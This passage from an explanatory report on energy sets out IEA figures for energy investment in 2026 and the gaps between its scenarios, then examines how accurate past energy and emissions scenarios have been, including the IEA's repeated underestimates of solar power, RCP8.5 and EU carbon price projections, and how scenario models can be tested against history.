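Falling costs also make it harder to compare investment totals across years. The IEA puts the cost of adding a gigawatt of solar power at about $3 billion in 2015 and $0.7 billion now. This year's $365 billion of solar investment would pay for about 520 gigawatts at the current cost, compared with about 120 at the 2015 cost. Investment in renewable power has fallen since 2024, partly because of policy changes in China and the United States and partly because panels got cheaper. Grid spending is rising by nearly 20 percent this year, but some of that increase reflects higher prices for transformers and cables.

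### Spending in 2026

| Investment in 2026 | Billion 2025 dollars |
|---|---|
| Oil supply | just under 500 |
| Natural gas supply | 330 |
| Coal supply | 180 |
| Low-emissions fuels | 30 |
| Renewable power | 665 |
| Nuclear power | over 80 |
| Gas-fired power | nearly 120 |
| Grids | 550 |
| Batteries for the power sector | over 100 |
| Electrification of vehicles, buildings and industry | about 400 |
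| Energy efficiency | about 350 |

The IEA groups these into $2.2 trillion for clean energy and $1.2 trillion for fossil fuels. The clean energy total includes all grid spending, even where the lines carry mostly coal power. Without grids, it falls to about $1.65 trillion.

Companies had committed around three-quarters of energy investment for 2026 before the Middle East conflict began, so the year's figures are a poor guide to how investors will respond to it. Data centres helped push orders for gas-fired power plants to a 25-year high in 2025, and investment in supplying data centres with energy exceeded $100 billion.

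### What the IEA's scenarios require

Under today's policy settings, the IEA expects investment in fuels to continue on its current trend of roughly $1 trillion a year. This fits its latest outlook, in which fossil fuel demand falls only incrementally in four of five possible futures (Beer 2026, *IEA Sees Permanent Change in Energy Use, Mixed Prospects for Fossil Fuels*).

The largest dollar difference between STEPS and the NZE is in clean energy investment. In the IEA's 2022 outlook, this investment in 2030 was a little over $2 trillion in STEPS and over $4 trillion in the NZE. The agency's 2023 net-zero roadmap raised the NZE figure to $4.5 trillion a year by the early 2030s.

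The original 2021 roadmap gave a more detailed breakdown. The table converts its figures from 2019 dollars, so they are approximate.

| Trillion 2025 dollars a year | Spending in 2026 | NZE in 2030, 2021 edition |
|---|---|---|
| All energy investment | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Power plants | about 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Grids | 0.55 | 1.0 |
| Oil and gas production | 0.55 | 0.44 (average for 2021–2030) |

The power plant row overstates the physical gap because the solar panel and battery prices in the 2021 edition predate the latest cost declines. The grid row probably doesn't overstate it, since grid equipment has become more expensive.

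Neither of those editions included the CPS. The closest substitute with a usable breakdown is the NGFS's Current Policies scenario. Guo and colleagues report how investment in 2050 changes between that scenario and Net Zero 2050 in GCAM, both in dollars and as a percentage, which is enough to work out the levels:

| GCAM in 2050, billion 2010 dollars a year | Current Policies | Net Zero 2050 | Change |
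|---|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuel supply and power | 1,190 | 320 | −870 |
| Renewable energy | 770 | 1,300 | +530 |
| Grids | 690 | 1,390 | +700 |
| Total of the three | 2,650 | 3,010 | +360 |

Total investment in the three categories rises by only 14 percent. In this model, reaching net zero mostly means shifting investment from wells and mines to power lines and renewables. The much larger increases reported in headlines come mainly from spending on electric vehicles.

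### How far the models agree

In *Energy investment needs for fulfilling the Paris Agreement*, McCollum, Zhou and colleagues (2018) used six process-based IAMs to estimate the low-carbon investment gap, which is the extra yearly spending needed beyond existing policies. According to *Major shift in energy investment needed to meet climate goals*, a news summary of the study, the gap by 2030 is $130 billion a year to meet countries' pledges at the time, $320 billion to limit warming to 2 °C and $480 billion to limit it to 1.5 °C.

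Estimates vary widely between models, which those single figures don't show. The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5 °C used results from six models to estimate the extra investment between 2016 and 2050. The central figure was $830 billion a year in 2010 dollars, with a range of $150 billion to $1.7 trillion.

In McCollum and colleagues' 2 °C pathways, low-carbon investment overtakes fossil investment by about 2025, which has happened according to the IEA's accounts. But investment in fossil fuel supply has stayed at about $1 trillion a year since 2023, so clean investment has largely added to fossil investment, whereas in the pathways it replaces much of it.

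Bertram and colleagues (2021) ran seven models with a limit on peak warming in *Energy system developments and investments in the decisive decade for the Paris Agreement goals*. In all seven, most of the early effort went into the power sector, especially solar, wind, grids and storage. The models differed considerably on total investment and on other low-carbon power plants.

The newest comparison, by Guo and colleagues, covers fewer models. In its Net Zero 2050 results for REMIND-MAgPIE and GCAM, investment in the energy transition rises from about $2.5 trillion in 2025 to between $5 trillion and $7 trillion in 2035. That is growth of 7 to 11 percent a year, faster than the economy but in line with recent experience. Electric vehicles, counted at their full price, account for $2 trillion to $3 trillion of the 2035 total.

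In MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM, by contrast, Net Zero 2050 requires only $0.8 trillion a year more energy investment than Current Policies in 2035, and $0.07 trillion more in 2050. The difference is small partly because the model doesn't report electric vehicles. It also relies more on forests and other land to absorb carbon dioxide, and planting forests doesn't count as energy investment. The low figures therefore don't show that reaching net zero would cost almost nothing.

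The models also differ in timing. REMIND-MAgPIE concentrates the extra spending before 2035, while in GCAM more of it comes after that. This difference would matter more than the 2050 total to a grid equipment supplier planning a factory.

### Paying for equipment instead of fuel

Ambitious pathways need more investment because they replace fuel with equipment. With the solar and gas plants from the carbon price section, a developer supplying one megawatt-hour a year for 25 years has to spend either $500 on solar panels or $200 on a share of a gas plant that will then burn $25 of gas each year.

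| Supplying one megawatt-hour a year for 25 years | Solar | Gas |
|---|---|---|
| Investment at the start | $500 | $200 |
| Fuel over 25 years, undiscounted | 0 | $625 |
| Total, undiscounted | $500 | $825 |
| Total, discounted at 5 percent | $500 | $552 |
| Total, discounted at 10 percent | $500 | $427 |

Choosing solar over gas makes investment in the power plant two and a half times as large, but it lowers total spending unless capital is expensive. Some of the money spent on gas repays the company that drilled the well, and the drilling is counted as investment elsewhere. The rest goes on running costs, taxes and profit, which investment tables leave out. Total investment is therefore a poor guide to whether one pathway costs more than another.

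The IEA estimates that clean energy investments made since 2015 cut fossil fuel import bills in 2025 by about $260 billion in total for China, the European Union, India, Southeast Asia, Japan and South Korea. China saved the most, around $110 billion. About a third of the total came from renewables and another third from efficiency. The gain for the world as a whole is smaller, because part of what importers save is income that exporters lose.

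The Middle East conflict strengthens the case for using less imported fuel, but the IEA reports that it has also raised long-term borrowing costs, which makes the investment needed to reduce those imports more expensive.

### Where the shortfall is

Emerging and developing economies other than China have two-thirds of the world's people but receive less than 30 percent of energy investment and only 20 percent of power sector investment. Per person, the rest of the world invests nearly five times as much in energy and about eight times as much in electricity.

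In REMIND-MAgPIE's Net Zero 2050 scenario, energy investment in the poorest of three income groups, which includes India and most of sub-Saharan Africa, grows up to fourfold by 2035. A fourfold increase would require growth of about 15 percent a year. The IEA expects clean energy investment in emerging markets outside China to grow by 4 percent in 2026, compared with 7 percent in China and the advanced economies. The country groups don't match exactly, but the gap between 4 and 15 percent is too large for that to matter much.

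The investment also goes to different things in rich and poor countries. In Net Zero 2050, electric vehicles account for up to 85 percent of the increase in rich countries, and households and car lenders already have ways to finance them. In the poorest group of countries, most of the increase goes into low-carbon energy supply, which depends on utilities, public budgets and foreign lenders. Companies in emerging economies outside China pay at least twice as much for finance as those elsewhere.

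This shortfall also matters outside net zero pathways. In the IEA's exploratory scenarios, these economies account for more than half of the growth in world energy investment over the next ten years, up from 10 percent over the past ten.

### Whether the world needs new oil and gas fields

In 2021, the IEA's net-zero roadmap concluded that the world needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those that companies had already approved. Campaigners took this as a judgment against the industry, and producers saw it as an attack. When the agency published a study in September 2025 of how fast output from existing fields declines, many readers thought it was backing away from its earlier conclusion.

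The two findings are compatible. According to the 2021 roadmap, oil supply would fall by over 8 percent a year if companies stopped all investment, and by around 4.5 percent a year if they maintained producing fields but developed no new ones. Demand in the NZE fell by just over 4 percent a year, to 24 million barrels a day in 2050, and fields already approved made up the small difference. The 2025 study also found a decline of about 8 percent a year without investment, and that nearly 90 percent of spending on oil and gas production since 2019 had gone to offsetting declines rather than meeting growth in demand.

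The disagreement is about demand. If the world starts from 100 million barrels a day and output falls by 4.5 percent a year, existing fields will produce about 32 million in 2050. That is more than enough for the NZE of 2021. In the CPS, where demand reaches 113 million, other sources would have to supply about 80 million barrels a day. Even holding output at today's level would take more than 45 million barrels a day from new conventional fields by 2050, according to the 2025 study. Approved projects and other kinds of supply would presumably fill the rest of the gap.

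Those who warn of under-investment assume that demand will hold steady or grow. OPEC, which expects growth, estimates that the oil industry needs to invest $18.2 trillion by 2050, or about $700 billion a year, compared with less than $500 billion now. Evans and Nam cite a report that some Republicans in the United States accuse the IEA of discouraging investment by projecting early peaks in demand. The evidence for that charge is thin. The IEA attributes low spending to shareholders' demand for spending discipline, cheaper drilling and a shift to quicker projects. Companies barely changed their plans for 2026 even when a war pushed up the oil price, so the IEA's projections are unlikely to have had much effect on their investment.

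The opposite warning is about stranded assets, which are investments that never earn back their cost because demand or prices fall. Suppose an oil field costs $15 a barrel to run and needs another $30 a barrel to repay its construction. At the STEPS price of $76 in 2050, it is very profitable. At the NZE price of $25, the owner loses money, recovering only a third of the construction cost. The owner still pumps oil that gets burned, because each barrel sells for more than its running cost.

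Semieniuk and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, estimated that a plausible change in expectations about climate policy would wipe out future oil and gas profits with a present value of more than $1 trillion. Private investors in rich countries would bear most of the loss, partly through pension funds.

Bertram and colleagues' results support the IEA's 2021 finding, with the same condition. In their pathways below 2 °C, the world still uses a good deal of oil and gas in 2030, and companies keep investing in existing infrastructure but might not need new fields.

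Spending on oil and gas production is $546 billion this year, about a quarter more than the 2021 NZE allowed for. Oil investment alone is well below what OPEC says its own outlook requires. The industry is thus investing for an outcome between the two.

Oil demand has risen since 2021, so to reach 24 million barrels a day by 2050, it would now have to fall by about 5.5 percent a year, faster than output declines at maintained fields. On that path, companies would have to close some existing fields early, and any new field would be even harder to justify. But the path is also less likely than it was in 2021. If companies stop developing fields while drivers keep buying petrol cars, there will be a shortage and high prices. Those prices would eventually reduce demand, but they would hurt the people least able to switch.

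Investors may be taking the bigger risk in natural gas. In 2025, companies approved a record amount of new capacity to export liquefied natural gas, over 100 billion cubic metres a year, nearly 90 percent of it in the United States. The industry is counting on price-sensitive buyers in Asia, who have been through two gas supply crises in five years and are importing more solar panels.

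## How accurate have past scenarios been?

A scenario's projections can miss because of its assumptions, the model or both, so scoring a scenario takes more than comparing its projections with what happened.

### Scoring a conditional projection

Suppose that in 2010 a model projected that a country would use 130 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 if its economy grew by 3 percent a year. The economy grew by only 2 percent a year, and the country used 110 terawatt-hours. A researcher then runs the 2010 model again with the actual growth rate and gets 118. The error of 20 terawatt-hours splits into two parts:

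total error = (projection − rerun) + (rerun − outcome) = 12 + 8

Of the total error, 12 terawatt-hours are input error, caused by the wrong growth rate, and 8 are model error, which remains even with the right growth rate. Only the model error is evidence against the model, but a utility that built power stations for 130 terawatt-hours loses the same amount of money whatever the source of the error.

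Outsiders can seldom do such a rerun because it requires the old model and its data. Instead, they usually compare the assumed inputs with the actual ones and judge how much of the projection's error the inputs could explain. They also have to check for errors that cancel, since a projection of energy demand can be right because the modeller overestimated economic growth and underestimated how much energy each dollar of output would need.

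If errors in past scenarios came only from random surprises, projections would be too high about as often as too low, and the chance that ten independent ones all missed on the same side would be 1 in 512. Successive editions of an outlook aren't independent, since one surprise can affect several of them, so a run of misses on the same side is more likely than that. But modellers see the latest outcomes before they publish the next edition, so if they keep missing on the same side, something in their method is biasing the results.

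Successive editions of a scenario can err in the same direction because of a rule about which policies they count. A scenario that counts only laws in force will show too little renewable power for as long as governments keep adding support. This does not refute any single edition, because governments changed the policies it assumed. Yet anyone who had planned with those editions would have underestimated renewable power every time.

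### American forecasts for the year 2000

*What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared long-range forecasts of US energy use in 2000 with actual use, about 103 exajoules.

| Forecast | Published | Energy use in 2000, exajoules | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, US government | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
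| Dupree, revised | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The oldest of the four came closest. Dupree and West assumed that use would keep growing at 3.6 percent a year, about as fast as in the previous two decades, but the 1973 oil embargo ended that trend a year later. Actual use was at the bottom of the range of dozens of 1970s forecasts that the US Department of Energy had collected. Almost every forecaster had considered such a low figure implausible.

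For most of these forecasts, it is hard to tell how much of the error came from the inputs and how much from the model. But the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson got energy prices roughly right in their 1979 forecast. They assumed oil at about $25 a barrel and electricity at about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour, in 2000 dollars, roughly what Americans paid in 2000. Prices therefore can't explain why the forecast was over 60 percent too high, although slower economic growth than they assumed may explain some of it.

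Craig and colleagues also cite a study of similar forecasts from 1980, which found that the models give the right energy use for 2000 only if someone enters prices several times higher than the actual ones. The study attributes this to the models' inability to represent technical progress that responds to events. When oil was very expensive in the early 1980s, people insulated their houses and bought smaller cars. The insulation remained after oil became cheap again, and a model that uses only the price in 2000 does not account for it.

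The 1963 study by Resources for the Future projected 1980 energy use almost exactly. It had projected steady growth, but energy use grew faster than that in the 1960s and much more slowly after the 1973 oil embargo. The two errors happened to cancel in 1980, but no longer did by 2000. Anyone who checked the study in 1980 would have concluded that its method worked. Its lead author, Hans Landsberg, was more modest in retrospect, writing that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

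Forecasts can also change the outcome. In the 1970s, the California Energy Commission correctly predicted that growth in electricity demand would slow, partly because nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. Its analysis then shaped state and later federal efficiency standards, which lowered demand further, and utilities cancelled many planned power stations. The commission reasoned well, but its forecast was accurate partly because of the policy that followed.

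### The US outlooks since 2005

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) regularly compares its past outlooks with what happened. Its latest review, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), covers editions since 2005. The table compares outcomes with the Reference case, which assumes that laws don't change and that policies with an end date expire.

| United States | Outcome compared with most projections | Reasons the EIA gives |
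|---|---|---|
| Total energy use | Lower | New efficiency rules, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic, less energy-intensive output |
| Coal use | Lower | Cheap shale gas, then environmental rules |
| Natural gas production | Higher | Better drilling, demand from power stations and abroad |
| Crude oil production | Higher | Better drilling, the end of export restrictions in 2015 |
| Gas and coal prices | Lower | Plentiful gas, shrinking demand for coal |
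| Wind and solar generation | Higher | Falling costs, repeated extensions of tax credits, state targets |
| Nuclear generation | Close | Some surprises from retirements and licence extensions |
| Electricity prices | Close or slightly lower | Cheaper fuel and renewables offset other costs |

The EIA says its projections are "not statements of what will happen" but of what could happen under given assumptions. That defence works well for part of the table. In the Reference case, the tax credits for wind and solar farms expired on schedule, but Congress extended them several times. New laws have also generally reduced energy use per dollar of output. Readers who know that the Reference case assumes current law can correct for both effects.

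The defence is weaker for oil and gas, because no law caused the improvements in shale drilling after about 2008, and the agency had cases designed to cover such surprises. In some years, gas production exceeded even the High Oil and Gas Supply case, which assumes larger resources and faster technical progress. The range of cases was too narrow, which is a worse failing than a poor central projection, because people use the range to judge how wrong the central projection might be.

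The EIA deserves only modest credit for projecting electricity prices accurately. It expected higher fuel prices and less renewable power than occurred, but cheaper gas and renewables offset the rising cost of investment and regulation. A utility would have done well to rely on the price projection, but the same outlook's projection of coal use served coal companies badly.

### Solar power in the World Energy Outlook

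The best-known failure in energy modelling is the IEA's repeated underestimation of solar growth. Hoekstra, Steinbuch and Verbong (2017), in *Creating Agent-Based Energy Transition Management Models That Can Uncover Profitable Pathways*, plotted the yearly solar additions projected in twelve IEA outlooks from 2002 to 2016 against actual additions. They used the IEA's central scenario, first called the Reference Scenario and later the New Policies Scenario, a forerunner of STEPS. Actual additions rose steeply, but in each outlook the projected additions stayed roughly flat from the latest actual figure.

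Koomey observes in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that the IEA kept raising the starting point of its solar projections but never seemed to change the trend after the first year. The central scenario in the next outlook, from 2018, showed yearly solar additions declining steadily until 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*.

In the New Policies Scenario of a 2017 joint report by the IEA and IRENA, solar capacity grew in a straight line from 228 gigawatts in 2015 to 1,800 in 2050, or by about 45 gigawatts a year. Hoekstra and colleagues point out that factories could already make more than 75 gigawatts of panels a year in 2016, so the scenario implied that many of them would stand idle. They slightly overstate the case, because owners also have to replace old panels. If panels last 25 years, the scenario requires an average of about 65 gigawatts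 a year, so the industry would still have had to shrink.

The world passed 1,800 gigawatts in 2024, 26 years earlier than in that scenario. By the end of 2025 it had just under 3,000 gigawatts, compared with about 680 on the straight line.

Extending the exponential trend would also have failed. Solar capacity grew by an average of 43.3 percent a year over the 26 years to 2015. Another ten years at that rate would have taken it to more than 8,000 gigawatts in 2025, nearly three times the actual figure. Actual growth over those ten years averaged about 29 percent a year. The exponential projection was closer than the straight-line one, which was too low by a factor of more than four, but neither would have been accurate enough for planning a grid.

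Solar costs also fell faster than projected. The IEA's scenario had large solar plants costing $1 a watt in 2030, and American developers reached that in 2017. Hoekstra and colleagues noted that if the price kept falling at the recent rate of 19 percent a year, it would reach 7 cents after another thirteen years, which they called "probably too optimistic". Their caution was justified, because on that path the price would have been about 23 cents in 2024, when the world average was 71 cents.

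It is less clear why the IEA kept underestimating solar growth, since its model is proprietary. Hoekstra and colleagues cite the explanation that its assumptions may have been circular. Flat additions produce little learning, so panels stay expensive, which then justifies flat additions. Assuming an inflexible grid would also have reduced the value of solar power in the model. Hoekstra and colleagues also suggest institutional bias but offer no evidence for it. They were promoting a competing type of model, which simulates individual buyers and companies, and the IEA's errors don't show that such a model would have done better.

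### Nuclear power, carbon capture and hydrogen

Projections have mostly overestimated the growth of large plants built on site. In 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast of fast-growing electricity demand and a rising nuclear share. Craig and colleagues say it was meant to sell nuclear power stations. In the same decade, the engineer Chauncey Starr extended a trend and suggested that power stations would use half of all US energy by 2000, but they used a third. Nuclear plants did not become cheaper as predicted, and new orders had stopped by the 1980s. In the mid-1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency expected several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity worldwide by 2000, but the actual figure was about 350.

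The EIA's recent nuclear projections were close to the outcome because most of the output comes from existing reactors, and the modeller mainly has to guess when those will close. Projecting how many new reactors a country will build is much harder.

The IEA's 2009 roadmap for carbon capture called for 100 large projects by 2020, storing around 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2020 there were about 26, with a capacity of roughly 40 million tonnes a year. The roadmap described what a climate target would require and was not a forecast, so the shortfall doesn't refute it. The shortfall does matter for later scenarios that store billions of tonnes a year by 2050, because they start from a much lower base than the roadmap called for and have less time.

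Hydrogen made with renewable electricity is the newest case. In *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, Odenweller and Ueckerdt tracked 190 projects that developers had announced for 2023.

| Electrolyser capacity due to start up in 2023 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Announced by 2021 | 4.3 |
| Announced by 2022 | 2.6 |
| Announced by 2023 | 1.0 |
| Operating on time | 0.3 |

The 0.3 gigawatts are 7 percent of what developers had announced by 2021, but this overstates how well the early announcements held up, because virtually none of the projects on the 2021 list started on time. The plants that opened came almost entirely from later lists. Of the capacity on the 2021 list, 86 percent was late and 14 percent had disappeared from the database. No projects without a final investment decision in 2021 or 2022 opened on schedule, and most of those with one were late too. The success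 rate for 2022 was similar, at 6 percent.

Odenweller and Ueckerdt give several possible explanations for the shortfall, including supply problems after the pandemic, expensive electricity during the European energy crisis and rising interest rates. They also see lasting problems. Electrolysers had become more expensive, few customers would sign contracts for costly hydrogen, and governments were slow to settle the rules for subsidies. Most of the missing capacity was delayed rather than cancelled, so some of it may still be built.

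People use developers' announcements to judge whether a scenario is on track. By 2023, developers had announced 422 gigawatts of electrolyser capacity for 2030. The median requirement for 2030 was 169 gigawatts in the IAM scenarios for 1.5 °C and 350 in those from companies and institutions such as the IEA, so the announcements exceeded both. But 97 percent of the announced capacity was still a concept or under feasibility study, and if only 7 percent of the total were built on time, there would be about 30 gigawatts in 2030. The IEA also lowered the electrolyser capacity that its NZE scenario requires in 2030 in successive editions, as electric cars and electric heating advanced.

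### Emissions baselines

The IPCC's no-policy baselines are the scenarios most often treated as forecasts. In *IPCC baseline scenarios have over-projected CO2 emissions and economic growth*, Burgess, Ritchie and colleagues (2020) found that energy emissions from 2005 to 2017 grew more slowly than in 83 percent of the baselines in the IPCC's fifth assessment and 73 percent of the SSP baselines used for the sixth.

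To find the source of the error, the researchers used the Kaya identity:

emissions = population × GDP per person × energy per unit of GDP × carbon dioxide per unit of energy

The growth rates of the four factors add up to approximately the growth rate of emissions. If a modeller gets three of them right but assumes that GDP per person will grow by 2.6 percent a year when it grows by 1.8 percent, projected emissions will be about 10 percent too high after twelve years.

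GDP per person was the main source of error. Population projections were quite accurate, and worldwide projections of energy per unit of GDP were consistent with what happened. Carbon dioxide per unit of energy was slightly too high in most baselines. Much of the error in rich countries came from the financial crisis, since leaving out 2008 and 2009 almost eliminates it, though doing so makes little difference in most poorer regions.

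The largest error was in economic growth, which modellers feed into most of these models. The record to 2017 is therefore weak evidence against the way the models represent energy, and better evidence against the growth figures. The baselines exclude climate policy, but the policies governments adopted are probably not the main reason emissions were lower, because their effect would have shown up mainly in the two energy factors.

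Burgess and colleagues also asked whether the world economy could catch up with the scenarios. If a scenario overestimated growth in GDP per person by one percentage point a year from 2005 to 2020, actual growth would have to exceed the scenario's by 0.75 points a year from 2020 to 2040 to close the gap. They consider this unlikely, given ageing populations, debt, the pandemic and the chance of further crises. They expect the carbon factor to matter more because the IEA projects much less coal use than the baselines do.

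Pedersen, Santos and colleagues (2020) reached a more positive conclusion in *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions*. They looked at four generations of IPCC scenarios and found that emissions since 1990 had been consistent with the medium scenarios in each. This is compatible with the findings of Burgess and colleagues, who compared growth since 2005 with a large collection of baselines. Pedersen and colleagues went back to 1990 where they could and used the few representative scenarios selected for each generation, some of which have low emissions even without climate policy.

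How accurate past scenarios appear depends heavily on the period examined. Emissions grew quickly from 1999 to 2012 and much more slowly afterwards. In 2007, critics complained that emissions were rising faster than in most of the fossil-intensive scenarios, and in 2013 others asked whether the top of the scenario range was too low. A few years later, critics said the scenarios were too high. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues use this history in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range* to argue against narrowing the range on the basis of recent trends.

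That argument is sound but limited, because staying within a wide range is an easy test. The match for the world total also hides errors that partly cancel. Poorer countries matched the scenarios with rapid growth or intense competition between regions, while rich countries matched those with more sustainable development. Pedersen and colleagues found a worse fit for renewable and nuclear energy, which matter to energy investors. Their co-author Detlef van Vuuren also leads the design of the new climate scenarios, so the assessment isn't fully independent.

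Van Vuuren and colleagues say that many pathways at the low end of the previous range also no longer fit the trends of this decade. This is partly because the emissions data dated from about 2015 and climate modellers finished their runs around 2020, so several "future" years had already passed when the results appeared.

### How RCP8.5 became business as usual

RCP8.5 is the clearest case of people treating a scenario as a forecast. Its emissions triple by 2100 and its coal use grows fivefold, with factories turning coal into vehicle fuel once oil runs short. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, say researchers chose it to represent about the 90th percentile of the baselines available at the time. Yet many studies presented it as the likely result of doing nothing. The paper attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios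 and the climate scientists who used them.

The confusion was more understandable than this account suggests. Climate scientists who wanted a no-policy case from the four standard pathways had a reason to pick RCP8.5. Burgess and colleagues report that the median baseline in the IPCC's fifth assessment was closer to it than to any of the other three. With so few pathways, the median could still be well below RCP8.5, and the IPCC's collection of scenarios differed from the one available when researchers chose RCP8.5. An IPCC report on the oceans in 2019 and the US National Climate Assessment of 2018 both used RCP8.5 as a reference scenario, although neither called it business as usual.

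In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and Peters argued that researchers should stop presenting the worst-case emissions pathway, RCP8.5, as the most likely one. Emissions were already below that pathway, and the International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario implied that the gap would widen. They proposed RCP4.5 or RCP6.0 as more realistic baselines, with about 3 °C of warming by 2100.

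Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in the same year that cumulative emissions up to 2050 under the IEA's scenario were closer to RCP8.5 than to the other pathways. Burgess and colleagues object that this is true only if future emissions from deforestation and farming are well above those in any SSP. The critics of RCP8.5 had the better case on energy, but Schwalm's comparison shows that a scenario can be wrong about coal and still be roughly right about total emissions over a few decades.

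The end of RCP8.5 led to a new misreading in May 2026, when President Trump claimed that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. Others credited climate policy with the whole reduction in projected warming for 2100, which falls by 1.7 °C, to 2.8 °C, when the first version of the new Medium scenario replaces RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues argue that the comparison should start from the average baseline of about 3.5 °C, which leaves a reduction of around 0.7 °C due to policy and cheaper technology. This is only an estimate, because nobody can observe the world without climate policy. The baseline is close to figures published before the Paris Agreement by the IEA (3.5 °C) and the research group Climate Action Tracker (3.6 °C).

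### Carbon prices expected for 2020

Europe's permit market offers the best test of carbon price projections, because the European Commission repeatedly published an expected price for 2020.

| Official projection | Price in 2020, euros per tonne, as published | In 2020 euros, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment, 2008 | 30 (2005 prices) | 37 |
| Revised analysis, 2010 | 16 (2008 prices) | 18 |
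| Reference scenario, 2013 | 10 (2010 prices) | 11 |
| Reference scenario, 2016 | 15 (2013 prices) | 16 |
| Actual average, 2020 | 25 | 25 |

The Commission's 2008 estimate for 2020 was about 50 percent too high, and its later ones were 25 to 55 percent too low. The estimates did not improve steadily as 2020 approached; the one made seven years ahead was further off than the one made ten years ahead.

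Input errors explain much of this. The financial crisis reduced industrial output just after the 2008 assessment, and companies bought large numbers of cheap credits from projects abroad. By 2013, the surplus had reached about 2 billion permits and the price had fallen below €5. The Commission's modellers then lowered their projections. Governments later agreed to withdraw and cancel surplus permits, and the price recovered.

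The 2008 assessment's accuracy for 2020 was therefore partly luck. A company that invested in 2008 expecting a price of about €30 would have received far less for most of the following decade. The 2016 reference scenario, by contrast, was too low. Its price for 2025 was €22.50, or roughly €30 in today's money, while permits cost at least €50 for nearly all of 2024 and 2025.

A change of government can completely undo a carbon price projection, as happened in Australia. In 2011, the Australian Treasury expected the country's new carbon price to start at A$23 a tonne in 2012 and reach about A$29 within three years. A new government abolished the carbon price in 2014, and no improvement to the Treasury's economic model would have prevented the resulting error.

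Carbon prices in scenarios with a climate target can't be tested this way, because governments haven't pursued those targets as the scenarios assume. Researchers could test a price only if governments charged it, by checking whether emissions fell as much as the model projected.

### Why the errors lean the way they do

Modular technologies such as solar panels have spread faster than modellers expected, while nuclear reactors, carbon capture and hydrogen plants have spread more slowly. Odenweller and Ueckerdt observe that carbon capture projects have failed at rates similar to hydrogen projects, unlike solar and wind projects. Different learning rates probably explain part of the difference, and a failed solar farm also costs its owner far less than a failed reactor. American shale gas also seems to fit the pattern, since companies drill thousands of similar wells and learn from each one.

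The way modellers collect information probably adds to the bias. A reactor or hydrogen plant appears on lists of planned projects years before it opens, and its developer has an incentive to give an optimistic opening date. Rooftop solar installations do not appear on such lists years ahead. A cautious modeller may therefore count too many large projects and too few small ones.

Being modular does not guarantee that a technology will spread quickly. In 1979, President Carter set a goal of meeting 20 percent of US energy needs from solar and other renewable sources by 2000, and the country fell far short. Solar panels were just as modular then, but they were far too expensive. Electrolysers today are only partly modular. Factories can mass-produce the stack, which splits water, but engineers still have to design much of the surrounding plant for its site. There are also few examples to judge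 from, and people remember large misses better than projections that were roughly right.

Nearly all these scenarios leave out shocks such as the 1973 oil embargo, the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and the 2026 energy shock. Modellers can't be expected to predict when shocks will happen, but leaving them out makes projected growth too high. If an economy grows by 2.6 percent in a normal year and shrinks by 1 percent in one year out of ten, a modeller who assumes 2.6 percent throughout will overestimate its size after 25 years by about 9 percent. Projected energy demand and emissions will then also be too high, unless other errors offset this one.

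### Testing the IEA's defence

The IEA answers criticism of its record by saying its scenarios are not forecasts. On this view, its projections of flat solar additions showed only what would happen if governments did no more than they had already promised. Governments then did more, above all in China, so the scenario's conditions no longer held.

Even scenarios that assumed much stronger policy had too little solar power, so policy alone does not explain the shortfall. The IEA's 2021 net-zero roadmap had the world adding 630 gigawatts of solar a year by 2030. The world added 698 gigawatts in 2025, without most of that pathway's policies. The solar cost projections that Way and colleagues collected from integrated assessment models were also far too high.

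This is strong but not conclusive evidence that the modellers misjudged the technology as well as the policies. Chinese support for solar manufacturers was itself a policy, and it went far beyond what most outsiders expected. It made panels cheap everywhere, including in countries that were cutting their own subsidies. An analyst could call the failure to anticipate that support an input error in every scenario the IEA published.

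The IEA could largely settle whether its policy assumptions or the model itself kept its solar projections too low by rerunning its 2010 or 2015 model with the policies that governments actually adopted. If solar additions still stayed flat, the fault would lie with the model.

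## How can a scenario model be tested against history?

The most direct test of a scenario model is a hindcast, in which researchers run the model over a past period and compare its output with what happened. In one kind, they rerun an old model with the policies and prices that actually followed. Few teams have done hindcasts, and even a perfect result wouldn't prove that the model is right about 2050.

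### Why a good fit proves little

In 1994, Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues argued in *Science* that nobody can verify, or prove true, a numerical model of a natural system. Such systems are open, meaning that things outside the model also affect the outcome. A river model may give the right water level because two mistakes cancelled, or the wrong one because the rainfall data were faulty. Observations can still confirm a model, in the weaker sense that each test it passes gives more reason to trust it.

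Energy models face a further problem because the energy system, unlike the laws of physics, keeps changing. A model can match the past fifty years and still be wrong about a future with a carbon price of $250 and a grid run mostly on solar power with hardly any coal, because no country has yet combined these conditions.

Several versions of a model can also fit the same history, as Wilson and colleagues point out. Suppose the price of petrol rose by 20 percent over a decade and drivers used 5 percent less. One modeller attributes the whole fall to the price, and another attributes it to better engines. Both models match the record, but if a carbon price then doubles the price of petrol, consumption falls by about 18 percent in the first model and not at all in the second.

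Wilson and colleagues review six ways of evaluating process-based IAMs. Apart from comparing published projections with later events, they are:

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Hindcast | Whether the model reproduces known outcomes | Whether the same relationships will hold in future |
| Historical patterns | Whether long-run trends in the model look realistic | Which part of the model causes a mismatch |
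| Simple models | Whether a few basic mechanisms explain the main trends | Effects of detailed policies |
| Model comparison | Which results depend on the choice of model | Whether all the models share an error |
| Sensitivity analysis | Which inputs matter most | Whether the equations are right |

### Two hindcasts with good world totals

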